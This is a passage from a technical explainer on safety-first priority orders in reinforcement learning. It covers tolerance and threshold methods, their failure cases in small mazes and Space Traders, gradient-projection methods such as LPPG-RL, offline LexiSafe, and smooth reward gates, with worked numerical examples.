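| Priority order | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
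| Priority order, with a separate collision estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The comparison favours the priority order but doesn't isolate its effect. The priority cars also learned safety and traffic rules with separate networks, which makes each task easier, and Li and Czarnecki tuned the safety tolerance by hand before testing. They tried several weightings for the weighted-sum car without much improvement, but acknowledge that a good one may exist. A better network, with the same ordering, cut the crash rate from 10.9 to 3.6 per cent, or about one crash in 28 episodes for the best car.

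### What a tolerance can cost

Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based method converges to a policy that is optimal under the strict lexicographic order, given five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning. This requires trying every action in every state infinitely often.
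- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two different actions, in any state and any tier.

Read literally, the last condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the lower tiers would never matter. The condition makes sense only if "gap" means the difference between unequal values. Even then, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the designer generally can't know the smallest gap in advance.

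A tolerance this small only absorbs estimation noise, so that two equally safe actions still count as equal when their estimates differ slightly. It doesn't allow the robot to trade safety for earnings. Shrinking the tolerance during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. If it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may keep treating equally safe actions as different forever.

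For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. In the long run, the agent's return on the top tier falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\tau + \gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each decision can give up as much as $\tau$ in safety value, and the losses add up. With $\tau$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the total can reach 1.0. If the safety reward is −1 for an accident that ends the run, a loss of 1.0 is as bad as a certain accident, so the guarantee offers no protection. Keeping the total loss to 0.01 requires $\tau$ = 0.0001.

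The bound is also tight. For example, a world might have one state and two actions, one with a reward of 0.01 at every step and the other with no reward. Their action values differ by only 0.01, because both are calculated as if the agent takes the better action at every later step. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 always treats the worse action as acceptable, so it may keep choosing it and lose the full 1.0.

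The guarantee covers only the top two tiers. A tolerance on safety lets more actions through, so the best available score on the second tier can't fall. But the action with that score may be one that the exact order would have excluded, and its value on the third tier could be anything. This matters little if the third tier is earnings, but a lot in an order like Nayebi's, where truthfulness comes third.

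Skalse and colleagues also compared their methods with constrained-learning algorithms in three simulated tasks. When balancing a pole on a cart, their value-based agent earned the most reward among the safer agents. In a grid with forbidden squares and random pushes, it was the safest agent but earned no reward.

The third task was a car crossing a busy junction. Agents trained with every method collided about as often as one that acted at random, yet they all increased their reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but for a safety gate it is closer to the opposite. If the agent can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones, its safety estimates may all lie within the tolerance, so the gate doesn't rule out any actions.

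### Near-ties that go in a circle

A tolerance creates a logical problem even when the agent knows every value exactly. Suppose two options count as equally safe if their safety values differ by no more than 0.005, and the agent then chooses the one with the higher task value.

| Option | Safety | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.999 | 10 |
| Y | 0.995 | 20 |
| Z | 0.991 | 30 |

Y beats X because their safety differs by only 0.004 and Y earns more. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because their safety differs by 0.008, which is too much to ignore. These preferences form a cycle, so no option is best. A training procedure that repeatedly compares the current policy with a slightly different one could repeat this cycle indefinitely. If it only compares policies that differ slightly, it could instead reduce safety steadily, by 0.004 each time.

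The procedure of Skalse and colleagues avoids this because it compares every option with the safest one available. Only X and Y fall within the tolerance, and the agent chooses Y. However, removing an option that the agent would not have chosen can make it choose a less safe one. If X becomes unavailable, Y is the safest remaining option, Z falls within the tolerance, and the agent chooses Z.

A fixed threshold avoids both problems. Each option's clipped safety value doesn't depend on the other options, so the comparison is an ordinary lexicographic order. With a threshold of 0.99, X, Y and Z tie on safety, and Z is chosen whether or not X is available.

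The drawback is that the choice can change abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, an option with safety 0.9900 and earnings of 11 beats one with safety 0.9899 and earnings of 1,000, although much larger differences in safety above the threshold make no difference to the gate. Where to set the threshold is a separate problem, but small errors near any threshold can have large effects.

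### Why the usual value equation fails

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works because ordinary returns are sums. The reward an agent has already collected adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best.

When a safety threshold applies to the total over a run, the best action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a robot may have at most one near miss per run. On the last street, it can hurry, which earns a reward of 50 and causes one near miss, or go slowly, which earns 10 and causes none. It should hurry unless it has already had a near miss. The street is the same in both cases, so a policy based only on the street must be wrong in one of them.

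*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes a two-objective agent whose score for an episode is the smaller of its two reward totals. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a further (4, 0) and a further (0, 4). If it remembers the first reward, it can always balance the totals and score 4. If it knows only its current state, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

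The standard repair is to add the reward collected so far to the state, which produces an augmented state. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show that a recursive equation then exists again, provided that it also includes the number of steps left. Without discounting, it is

$$V(s, R, n) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\, R + r(s,a),\, n-1\big),$$

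where $R$ is the list of rewards collected so far, $n$ is the number of steps left, and $V(s,R,0)$ is the designer's score for the final totals.

To keep the number of cases manageable, Peng and colleagues round the collected rewards to a grid. Their guarantee that the result is nearly optimal requires a smooth score, meaning that a tiny change in the totals changes the score only slightly. A hard gate is not smooth, so the guarantee does not cover it. An engineer can still use the algorithm with a hard gate, but rounding may move a run's total to the wrong side of the threshold.

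Tercan and Prabhu work out a version for a single threshold. In their example, a driver crosses the country on toll roads, and an employer refunds the tolls up to a fixed budget. The driver wants the most enjoyable destination within that budget. Tercan and Prabhu add the remaining money to the state and give a reward only on arrival. The reward is the pleasure of the destination if the driver is within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspending. They prove that this reward ranks trips exactly as the thresholded order does. An ordinary algorithm can then solve the problem, but early in training it may learn to avoid arriving anywhere, because every arrival brings a penalty until it learns to stay within budget.

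The proof applies to individual trips. If tolls are random, an agent that maximises the average of this reward will accept some chance of overspending to reach a sufficiently enjoyable destination. How much risk it accepts for a given gain in enjoyment depends on the size of the penalty, so the penalty acts as the trade-off weight that the gate was meant to remove.

An augmented state also has a practical drawback that Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs rewards after training, but an agent that uses its running total still does. Researchers often train robots with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or a simulator's internal variables, which may not be available where the robot works. A robot with a safety gate therefore has to keep measuring its near misses after training. If the sensor it uses for this fails, it can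 no longer determine whether the gate is open.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, but warn against adding it to an agent that has already been trained. In their example, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), when the true reward was (4, 0) or (0, 4). The agent would again choose wrongly half the time and average 2. If the environment also offers a route that always gives (3, 3), the agent should take it and score 3, but it learns to do so only if it trains with the predicted rewards from the start.

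### Two flights and a threshold of 0.88

Remembering past rewards is not enough when the threshold applies to an average over many runs. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a small problem called Space Traders. A ship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly indirectly, fly directly or teleport, and the faster methods fail more often. The agent must complete at least 88 per cent of its missions and, subject to that, take as little time as possible.

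The table gives the success probability and average time for all nine deterministic policies.

| Outward leg | Return indirect | Return direct | Return by teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.00, time 22 | 0.90, time 19.9 | 0.85, time 12 |
| Direct | **0.90, time 14.5** | 0.81, time 12.6 | 0.765, time 5.5 |
| Teleport | 0.85, time 8.5 | 0.765, time 6.7 | 0.72, time 0 |

Three policies meet the threshold of a 0.88 probability of success. The fastest is to fly out directly and return indirectly, but thresholded Q-learning doesn't find it because it works backwards from the end of the mission. At planet B, the indirect route succeeds with probability 1.0 and the direct route with probability 0.9. Both exceed the threshold, so the agent chooses the direct route, which is faster. At planet A, only the indirect route then keeps the whole mission's probability of success above 0.88. The resulting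 policy is exactly as safe as the fastest qualifying one, but takes 5.4 units longer.

The mistake happens at planet B, where the right choice depends on how many missions failed before reaching it. A ship at B has no information about those failures. Ding and colleagues explain that the agent would have to consider every path its policy might produce and how likely each is, whereas Q-learning uses only information about the current state. The robot at the street crossing had the same difficulty when half its customers had cancelled before it arrived.

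Adding past rewards to the state doesn't help with safety here, because the ship receives its safety reward of 1 only at the end of a successful mission. Ding and colleagues tried redesigning the reward, among other fixes. To see why this might work, suppose the safety reward is −1 when a failure happens and 0 for success. The threshold becomes −0.12. After a direct outward flight, the agent arrives at B with an expected safety reward of −0.1 in its running total. A direct return would bring this to −0.2, which is below the threshold, so the agent correctly chooses the indirect return.

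The sum of −0.20 is slightly too low. The true figure for two direct flights is −0.19, because the second flight takes place only if the first succeeds. With a threshold between these two values, the agent would reject a policy that qualifies. Ding and colleagues built variations of Space Traders to show that a method that solves the original can fail after a small change.

They tested two other repairs. One also uses statistics about the agent's overall performance to choose actions. The other lets the agent commit to a multi-step plan. In Space Traders, the agent chooses among nine plans at planet A, where it can compare the success of whole missions. But with three actions per step, a ten-step problem would have 59,049 fixed sequences of actions.

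Noise makes these problems worse. In ordinary Q-learning, a small error can only make the agent prefer an action that is nearly as good as the best, but with a threshold, the same error can make it accept an action with very different results. At planet B, for example, teleporting takes no time and is ruled out only because its success rate of 0.85 is below the threshold.

In the main experiments, each new result moved the estimate 1 per cent of the way towards that result, so the estimate fluctuates around 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.025. Roughly one time in nine it is above 0.88, and the agent then plans to teleport. Ding and colleagues let the learning rate fall to zero during training so that the estimates could settle, which allowed them to separate the effect of noise from that of purely local decisions. They conclude that noisy estimates are critical to whether these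 algorithms are stable and converge.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify sensitivity to overestimation as another problem. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Unsafe actions are therefore most likely to pass a safety gate when the agent has overestimated their safety.

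### Lost in the maze

In 2011, Vamplew and colleagues compared thresholded Q-learning with weighted sums in three grid worlds, as Tercan (2022) recounts in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*. Thresholds did much better when no weighted sum would choose the good compromises. For instance, if three policies score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), every choice of weights favours one of the extremes over the middle one.

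Weighted sums did better than thresholded Q-learning when rewards arrived during an episode and not only at the end, because thresholded Q-learning ignored the rewards the agent had already received. Safety penalties usually arrive during the episode, for example when the agent has a near miss or enters a forbidden square. Tercan and Prabhu list Li and Czarnecki's car as a success, and they classify its safety objective as one with rewards only at the end.

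Tercan and Prabhu found another failure of thresholded Q-learning in a tiny maze. The goal is two steps from the start, but the direct path crosses a bad tile, and a detour around it takes four steps. The first priority is to reach the goal, which pays a reward of 1, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The obvious solution is to take the detour, but thresholded Q-learning can't find it with any single threshold.

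With discounting, an action's value is higher the closer it brings the agent to the goal. No action meets a high threshold until the last step, so the agent considers only the goal and walks over the bad tile. If the threshold is low enough to permit the detour, then when the agent is next to the goal, bumping into a wall also meets the threshold, since the agent could still reach the goal on the next step. Bumping into a wall avoids bad tiles just as well as finishing does, so the agent may never finish. The action values are calculated as if the agent will head straight for the goal afterwards, but it can choose the wall again at every step.

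A tolerance doesn't solve this. It must be at least $\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$ to permit the detour, but smaller than $1-\gamma$ to make the agent take the last step. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, these limits are 0.171 and 0.1, so no tolerance satisfies both. Tercan and Prabhu show that a suitable tolerance exists only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, and designers usually choose a value close to 1.

A longer maze had four rows of bad tiles, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. Avoiding any row takes two extra steps, so a sensible compromise is to go around the worse rows and walk through the milder ones. Neither a fixed threshold nor a tolerance can produce this behavior. A fixed threshold that permits a detour near the start also permits every later one, because action values rise on the way to the goal. A tolerance that permits a detour near the goal also permits every earlier one, because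 discounting shrinks the loss in value from detours farther from the goal. The designer would need a different setting for each part of the maze.

Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs and reported the unsuccessful ones too:

- They updated each estimate with the action that the agent actually took next, instead of the best one. The policy kept oscillating.
- They gave the secondary objective a threshold of its own, and returned to the main objective to choose among the actions that passed both. The results depended heavily on the two thresholds, which interacted in complicated ways.
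- They calculated the main objective's value on the assumption that the agent will next take whichever acceptable action is best for the secondary objective. This removes the false optimism but creates a loop. Once bumping into the wall passes the threshold, the agent expects to keep doing it, so its value falls below the threshold. The agent then expects to head for the goal again, and the value recovers.

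A small buffer around the threshold stops the loop from changing the agent's behaviour, but the quality of the final policy then depends on the initial estimates.

Their preferred remedy is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of using action values. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. When reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 runs did. These are modest figures for small mazes, but thresholded Q-learning failed completely in both settings.

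### Agents that try to leave things as they were

One use of these methods in AI safety is building low-impact agents, which do their tasks while changing as little else as possible. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) treats task performance and impact as separate objectives and tests several non-linear ways of combining them.

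The 2021 paper's measure of impact is potential-based. A potential assigns a number to every state, and the agent's reward for a step is the change in that number. Suppose the number is minus the count of objects out of place. A robot that moves a chair to get past loses 1 and regains it by putting the chair back, but if it breaks a vase, it loses 1 permanently. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the current state's number minus the initial state's, so the agent is penalized only for lasting effects.

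With such a measure, the agent also doesn't have to remember its past impact, because the current state determines the total. Vamplew and Foale note that the state doesn't need to be augmented if the agent has always collected the same reward by the time it reaches a given state. An undiscounted potential meets this condition when the starting point is fixed. Random events can still cause problems if the threshold applies to the average over many runs.

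Smith and colleagues prefer to replace the gate with a smooth rule that penalises losses more steeply as they grow. Their agent sometimes did better than a thresholded one, even on the safety objective. They leave open whether to apply such a rule to each step's reward or to the action values, a choice that can change the agent's behaviour. A rule applied to each reward penalises a single loss of 10 much more than ten losses of 1. Undiscounted action values already add up the future losses, so a rule applied to them treats both cases the same.

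## Keeping the priority order while a policy is trained

An agent that filters actions by their safety values has to compare the actions one by one, which it cannot do when it chooses a steering angle or motor torque from a continuous range. Policy-gradient methods avoid this comparison by adjusting the policy in many small updates, so those updates have to preserve the priority order.

### When gradients conflict

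The policy is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The gradient of a return is the direction of parameter change in which that return rises fastest, and the agent estimates it from its own runs. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the safety return $J_s$ and $g_t$ for the gradient of the task return. An update of size $\alpha$ in direction $d$ changes safety by roughly $\alpha$ times the dot product of $g_s$ and $d$:

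$$J_s(\theta + \alpha d) \approx J_s(\theta) + \alpha\, g_s \cdot d.$$

The two gradients conflict when $g_s \cdot g_t$ is negative, because following the task gradient then lowers safety.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $g_s = (3, 4)$ and $g_t = (2, -4)$. The dot product is 6 − 16 = −10. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, an update along the task gradient raises the task return by 0.20 and lowers safety by 0.10. Projection removes the part of the task gradient that points against safety:

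$$d = g_t - \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s = (2, -4) + 0.4\,(3, 4) = (3.2, -2.4).$$

This direction is perpendicular to $g_s$, so safety does not change to first order. The task return rises by 0.16 instead of 0.20.

The projected direction is itself a weighted sum of the task and safety gradients. The safety gradient's weight is 0.4 here, but the agent recalculates it at every update. If the task reward rises tenfold, the task gradient becomes (20, −40), the weight rises to 4, and the direction stays perpendicular to $g_s$. With the weight fixed at 0.4, the update would lower safety by 0.9.

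### Learning safety faster than the task

Skalse and colleagues keep the order without projecting. In their policy-based method, the agent first maximises safety until it settles at some level $k$. It then maximises the task return on the condition that safety stays above $k - \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance that shrinks during training. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition, so the agent maximises

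$$J_t + \lambda\,(J_s - k + \tau).$$

A third tier would add a second condition and a second multiplier. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is attainable, as they would with a CMDP, because the level of safety the agent reaches becomes the limit.

Completing one tier before starting the next can be slow, so the method trains all tiers together at different speeds. Let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$ be the learning rates for safety and the task. Both shrink during training, but $\beta_t$ shrinks faster, so safety has nearly settled by the time the task objective has much effect. The multiplier changes more slowly still. The combined update is

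$$(\beta_s + \lambda\beta_t)\, g_s + \beta_t\, g_t.$$

The safety gradient's weight relative to the task gradient is $\beta_s/\beta_t + \lambda$, which grows without limit. For example, if $\beta_s = t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_t = t^{-0.9}$ after $t$ updates, $\beta_s/\beta_t$ is about 8 after a thousand updates and 63 after a million. A weight that keeps growing can approach strict priority, which no fixed weight can express when safety varies continuously.

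Skalse and colleagues prove that if the underlying learning algorithm finds a locally best policy for one reward, the lexicographic version finds a locally best policy for the ranked rewards, apart from approximation error. The "safest" policy it finds may therefore be safer only than similar policies. They also prove a global guarantee for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy-gradient algorithm), but it relies on strong assumptions, and the error disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide.

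They tested two versions, one built on PPO and one on another standard algorithm, A2C, against three constrained methods. In the pole-balancing task, where the cart had to stay inside a safe region, the constrained methods had these goals:

- RCPO maximised reward while keeping the average cost at or below 10.
- VaR_AC maximised reward while keeping the cost under 10 with probability at least 0.95.
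- AproPO looked for any policy with a reward between 90 and 350 and a cost between 0 and 10.

Skalse and colleagues report learning curves from ten runs per method, so the comparison only ranks the methods. Both lexicographic versions reduced the cost more aggressively than RCPO and AproPO and earned less reward. Their objectives required this, while those of RCPO and AproPO allowed some cost. VaR_AC had trouble staying safe.

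The grid with forbidden squares is better evidence for the lexicographic method. The method's two versions were about as safe there as RCPO and VaR_AC, and they earned the most reward. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

At the busy junction, where all the methods failed on safety, each collision had a cost of 1 and RCPO's limit was an average cost of 1, so a car that crashed once on every trip would have met the limit.

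### A margin for curvature

Tercan and Prabhu use projection, but they point out that a step at right angles to the safety gradient can still lower safety. Suppose safety falls by the square of the policy's distance from an ideal setting, and that distance is 1. A sideways step of 0.1 increases the squared distance to 1.01, so safety falls by 0.01. The approximation above ignores this loss, which adds up over many steps.

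The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm therefore adds a safety margin. The update must make an angle of at most $90^\circ - \Delta$ with the gradient of each objective it protects, which confines it to a cone around that gradient. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the ordinary projection. In the numerical example, $\Delta = 10^\circ$ gives an update that raises safety by about 0.03 and the task return by 0.13, so the margin reduces the gain in task return.

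Each update has three steps:

1. Find the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold. If there is none, take the last objective.
2. Project its gradient onto the cone of each higher-ranked objective in turn.
3. Check that the result lies inside all the cones. If it doesn't, stop, because the algorithm has found no way to improve this objective at the chosen level of caution.

An optional rule leaves out any objective that is well above its threshold. The agent can then give up surplus safety for task reward, which a thresholded order allows.

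Tercan and Prabhu first tried the algorithm on two formulas:

$$F_1 = -4x^2 - y^2 + xy, \qquad F_2 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-0.5)^2.$$

$F_1$ had priority over $F_2$, with a threshold of −0.5. The two objectives conflict, since $F_1$ is −3.75 at the point where $F_2$ is highest. With $\Delta = 2^\circ$, the algorithm optimized only $F_1$ until it reached its threshold, then improved $F_2$ while keeping $F_1$ above that threshold.

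They prove that no higher-ranked objective falls if the steps are small enough and every objective is smooth and concave, like a single rounded hill. The returns of a neural-network policy rarely have that shape. Their agent also estimates each gradient from one episode and uses the same episode to judge whether an objective has reached its threshold, so one lucky episode can open the gate for one update. This may partly explain why many of their maze runs failed.

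The margin mattered in a test called Fruit Tree Navigation. Five left-or-right choices lead to one of 32 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients, and the agent must find the fruit that best fits a ranked list of requirements. Ordinary projection and thresholded Q-learning both failed. In results averaged over three runs, the cone method succeeded with a suitable $\Delta$, but the designer has to find that value.

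### Projecting for every tier at once

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that such methods need thresholds matched to the scale of each reward, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their method has no thresholds by default. To improve a given tier, it looks for the direction closest to that tier's gradient that, to a first approximation, doesn't lower performance on any higher tier.

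With several tiers, projecting once for each is not enough, because removing a conflict with the second tier can bring back a conflict with the first. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles through the tiers repeatedly and converges to the nearest permitted direction. It stores the correction it made for each tier so that it can partly undo it on the next pass. With three tiers, the algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. This advantage disappeared in a test with 100 goals.

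Training stalls if the higher tiers rule out every update direction. To avoid this, the method picks a tier at random for each update and improves it while protecting only the tiers above it. If no direction does both, the method moves up a tier and tries again.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's priorities were to stay on the map, then avoid the obstacle, then reach the goal. It scored 1 for each step on the map, up to 100. An obstacle score of 0 means it never entered the obstacle. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten training runs of a million steps each.

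| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 100 ± 0 | −19 ± 1 | 714 ± 52 |
| Skalse and colleagues' method with PPO | 100 ± 0 | −20 ± 1 | 740 ± 13 |
| LPPG-RL without random choice of tier | 100 ± 0 | −12 ± 17 | 704 ± 164 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 427 ± 58 |

Only the full method learned to go around the obstacle. The others cut through it and so scored higher on the goal. With two goals, the full method also followed the priority order it was given. It scored 587 on the green goal and 459 on the red goal when green came first, and 426 on green and 591 on red when red came first.

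However, the full method scored lowest on the top priority. Leaving the map ended the episode, so an average of 98 means that the agent sometimes left. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the random exploration that remained in the policy, which is plausible. But under a strict priority order, a score of 100 ranks above 98 regardless of how well the agent handles the obstacle. The full method ranks first only if 98 counts as good enough, which amounts to setting a threshold on the top priority.

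The same thing happened with a simulated human figure whose priorities were, in order, to stay upright, move forward and save effort. LPPG-RL scored 108 for moving forward, against 62 for ordinary PPO with the environment's default weights, and reduced the effort penalty from 27 to 16. But it scored lower on staying upright, its top priority, with 543 against PPO's 571, although that difference is within the spread of the five runs. Qiu and colleagues explain that the method chooses tiers at random during training, so only part of the training goes to staying upright.

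Their convergence theorem also has a gap. It limits the step size to

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\, g_i \cdot d}{L_i \|d\|^2}$$

for every tier $i$, where $L_i$ measures how sharply that tier's return curves. But when the projection has to resolve a conflict, it produces a direction with $g_i \cdot d = 0$ for at least one higher tier, and the largest permitted step is then zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the updates for which the projection was needed. Tercan and Prabhu's margin avoids this. With $\Delta = 10^\circ$ in the numerical example, the same formula permits steps of up to about $0.48/L_i$.

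### Safe policies from unsafe training

Skalse and colleagues state that their method offers a safe policy once training ends, but not safety during training. They contrast it with methods such as constrained policy optimisation, which also aim for safety while the policy is learning.

Projection is meant to preserve safety with each update, but it preserves only the current level, and an untrained policy is usually dangerous. A robot that has an accident in half of its runs satisfies the rule as long as its accident rate doesn't rise. In a successful maze run, Tercan and Prabhu's agent met the bad-tile objective very rarely at first and improved only with practice.

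Qiu and colleagues show the same pattern in snapshots of training. After 10,000 steps, their agent headed for the goal through the obstacle and left the map. At about 30,000 steps, it began to find detours around the obstacle. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, so this took at least 300 episodes. Such mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but a delivery robot trained in the real world would make them among people.

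A designer could train the policy in simulation first, or start from a safe policy and use projection to keep it safe. They could also add a safety critic that intervenes when the agent is about to do something dangerous.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, an agent learns only from existing records, so it takes no actions during training and can't cause accidents. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines offline learning with a priority order. Some risk remains, because someone had to collect the records, which may include unsafe runs, and the policy's first real test comes when it is put to use.

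LexiSafe trains one policy network in two phases, and the basic algorithm alternates between them at every update. In the safety phase, it estimates each recorded action's cost advantage $A_c$, which is how much more future cost the action brings than is typical in that state. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{-A_c}$ in the standard setting. An action with $A_c = 1$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one with $A_c = -1$ gets 2.7. Imitation also keeps the policy close to the data, where the estimates are most reliable.

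In the reward phase, the weight becomes

$$e^{A_r - \lambda A_c},$$

where $A_r$ is the corresponding advantage in reward. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the estimated cost exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose an action has $A_r = 2$ and $A_c = 1$. Its weight is 7.4 when $\lambda$ = 0 and 0.37 when $\lambda$ = 3. This phase is therefore constrained learning with a multiplier, and a large enough reward advantage can still outweigh the cost at any given moment.

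Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with five other offline methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, using 250 test runs per task. They divided each cost by its limit, so any figure below 1 counts as safe. LexiSafe, FISOR and LSPC-O stayed below 1 on all 12 tasks. The other three methods exceeded the limit on three, five and eight tasks.

| Method | Reward, 5 Safety Gymnasium tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 Bullet Safety Gym tasks | Cost |
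|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward of the three, but it also had a higher safety cost. Yang and colleagues reply that once the cost is below the limit, its exact value doesn't matter. That is consistent with treating safety as a threshold, but a designer whose first priority was the lowest possible cost would choose FISOR.

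A second version handles several ranked costs. Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated car with separate costs for crashing and speeding. When crashing was ranked first, training reduced the crash cost while the speeding cost stayed fairly high, then reduced the speeding cost, and then raised the reward. When speeding was ranked first, the first two stages switched order.

They also trained cars on a weighted sum, with the speeding weight fixed at 1 and crash weights from 10 to 5,000. None was satisfactory, and raising the crash weight didn't reliably reduce crashes. This shows that weights are hard to tune in offline learning, but not that every weighted sum would fail, because the sweep varied only one of the two weights and very large penalties can make a network's values harder to learn.

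LexiSafe also comes with a bound on how many recorded steps, $N$, it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of its safety and reward targets:

$$N = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{T^4}{\varepsilon^2}\; nL\, \max\{c_m^2\, C_{\text{safe}},\; r_m^2\, C_{\text{perf}}\}\right).$$

Here $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, $n$ the number of network parameters and $L$ the number of layers, while $c_m$ and $r_m$ are the largest cost and reward per step. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the length of the task takes sixteen times as much. The experiments used $\gamma$ = 0.995, which makes $T^4$ 1.6 billion, so the bound shows how the data requirement grows but is not useful for deciding how much data to collect.

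Yang and colleagues describe these as the first such bounds for lexicographic safe learning, but their comparison lists an earlier bound for lexicographic agents that learn by acting, so what is new is the offline setting. With several costs, the safety part of the bound grows in proportion to the number of phases.

The proof bounds the cost of the policy from the safety phase and the reward of the policy from the reward phase. No theorem bounds the cost after the reward phase has changed the network, which is when the policy is most likely to become less safe, so the proof doesn't establish that the finished policy is safe. The evidence on the finished policy's safety comes from the 12 simulated tasks.

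The coverage terms $C_{\text{safe}}$ and $C_{\text{perf}}$ measure how much more often a situation arises under the learned policy than in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are hard to estimate in practice. If a delivery robot's dataset contains no icy streets, coverage fails for any policy that drives on them, and the bound no longer applies.

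## Gates written into the reward function

Filtering actions and projecting gradients both change the learning algorithm. A designer can instead write the priority into the reward and leave the algorithm alone. Let $x$ be a safety measure for the current step, such as the delivery robot's distance from the nearest person, and let $\bar x$ be its threshold. A hard gate gives the reward

$$r = r_{\text{safe}} + \mathbb{1}[x \ge \bar x]\; r_{\text{task}},$$

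where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A smooth gate replaces the indicator with a factor that changes gradually, for example

$$r = r_{\text{safe}} + g(x)\, r_{\text{task}}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - \bar x)/\kappa}}.$$

The width $\kappa$ sets how gradual the change is. A gate can also depend on predicted danger. Some rewards for language models have the same form.

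### What the agent can learn from each gate

Suppose the threshold is 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 0.1 metres.

| Distance from the nearest person | Hard gate | Smooth gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 m | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 m | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 m | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 m | 1 | 0.88 |

An agent learns by comparing the rewards of the actions it tries. Under the hard gate, a robot that moves from 0.8 to 0.9 metres gains no task reward, so only the safety reward can draw it further away. If the safety reward is only a collision penalty, the robot has to find the 1-metre line by chance. Under the smooth gate, the same move more than doubles its task reward. A larger task reward also gives the robot more reason to keep its distance, whereas in a weighted sum it makes safety matter less.

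The smooth gate still allows trade-offs. A robot keeps 12 per cent of its reward at 0.8 metres and 88 per cent at 1.2 metres, so coming closer is worthwhile for a job whose reward is more than about 7.4 times as large. Multiplying every job's reward by ten doesn't change this, because only the ratio matters. Under the hard gate, no ratio is high enough to make coming closer worthwhile.

A smaller $\kappa$ makes the gate stricter but weakens the learning signal. At $\kappa$ = 0.02, a robot at 0.8 metres receives less than a ten-thousandth of its task reward. The same difficulty arises in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026), where a simulated four-legged robot must bring its arm to a target up to 2.5 metres away. A narrow reward curve gives almost no reward at the start, and a wide one gives nearly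 the same reward for an error of 10 centimetres as for one of 2. The reward function therefore uses narrower curves as the error shrinks.

Switching abruptly between curves can lower the reward even as the robot's error shrinks. Suppose the reward is $e^{-\text{error}/\text{width}}$, with a width of 1 metre above an error of 0.5 metres and 0.2 metres below it. When the error falls past 0.5 metres, the reward drops from 0.61 to 0.08, and it doesn't recover until the error is down to 0.1 metres. The abrupt switch evidently did not prevent learning, since the trained robot reached a mean position error of 3.22 centimetres.

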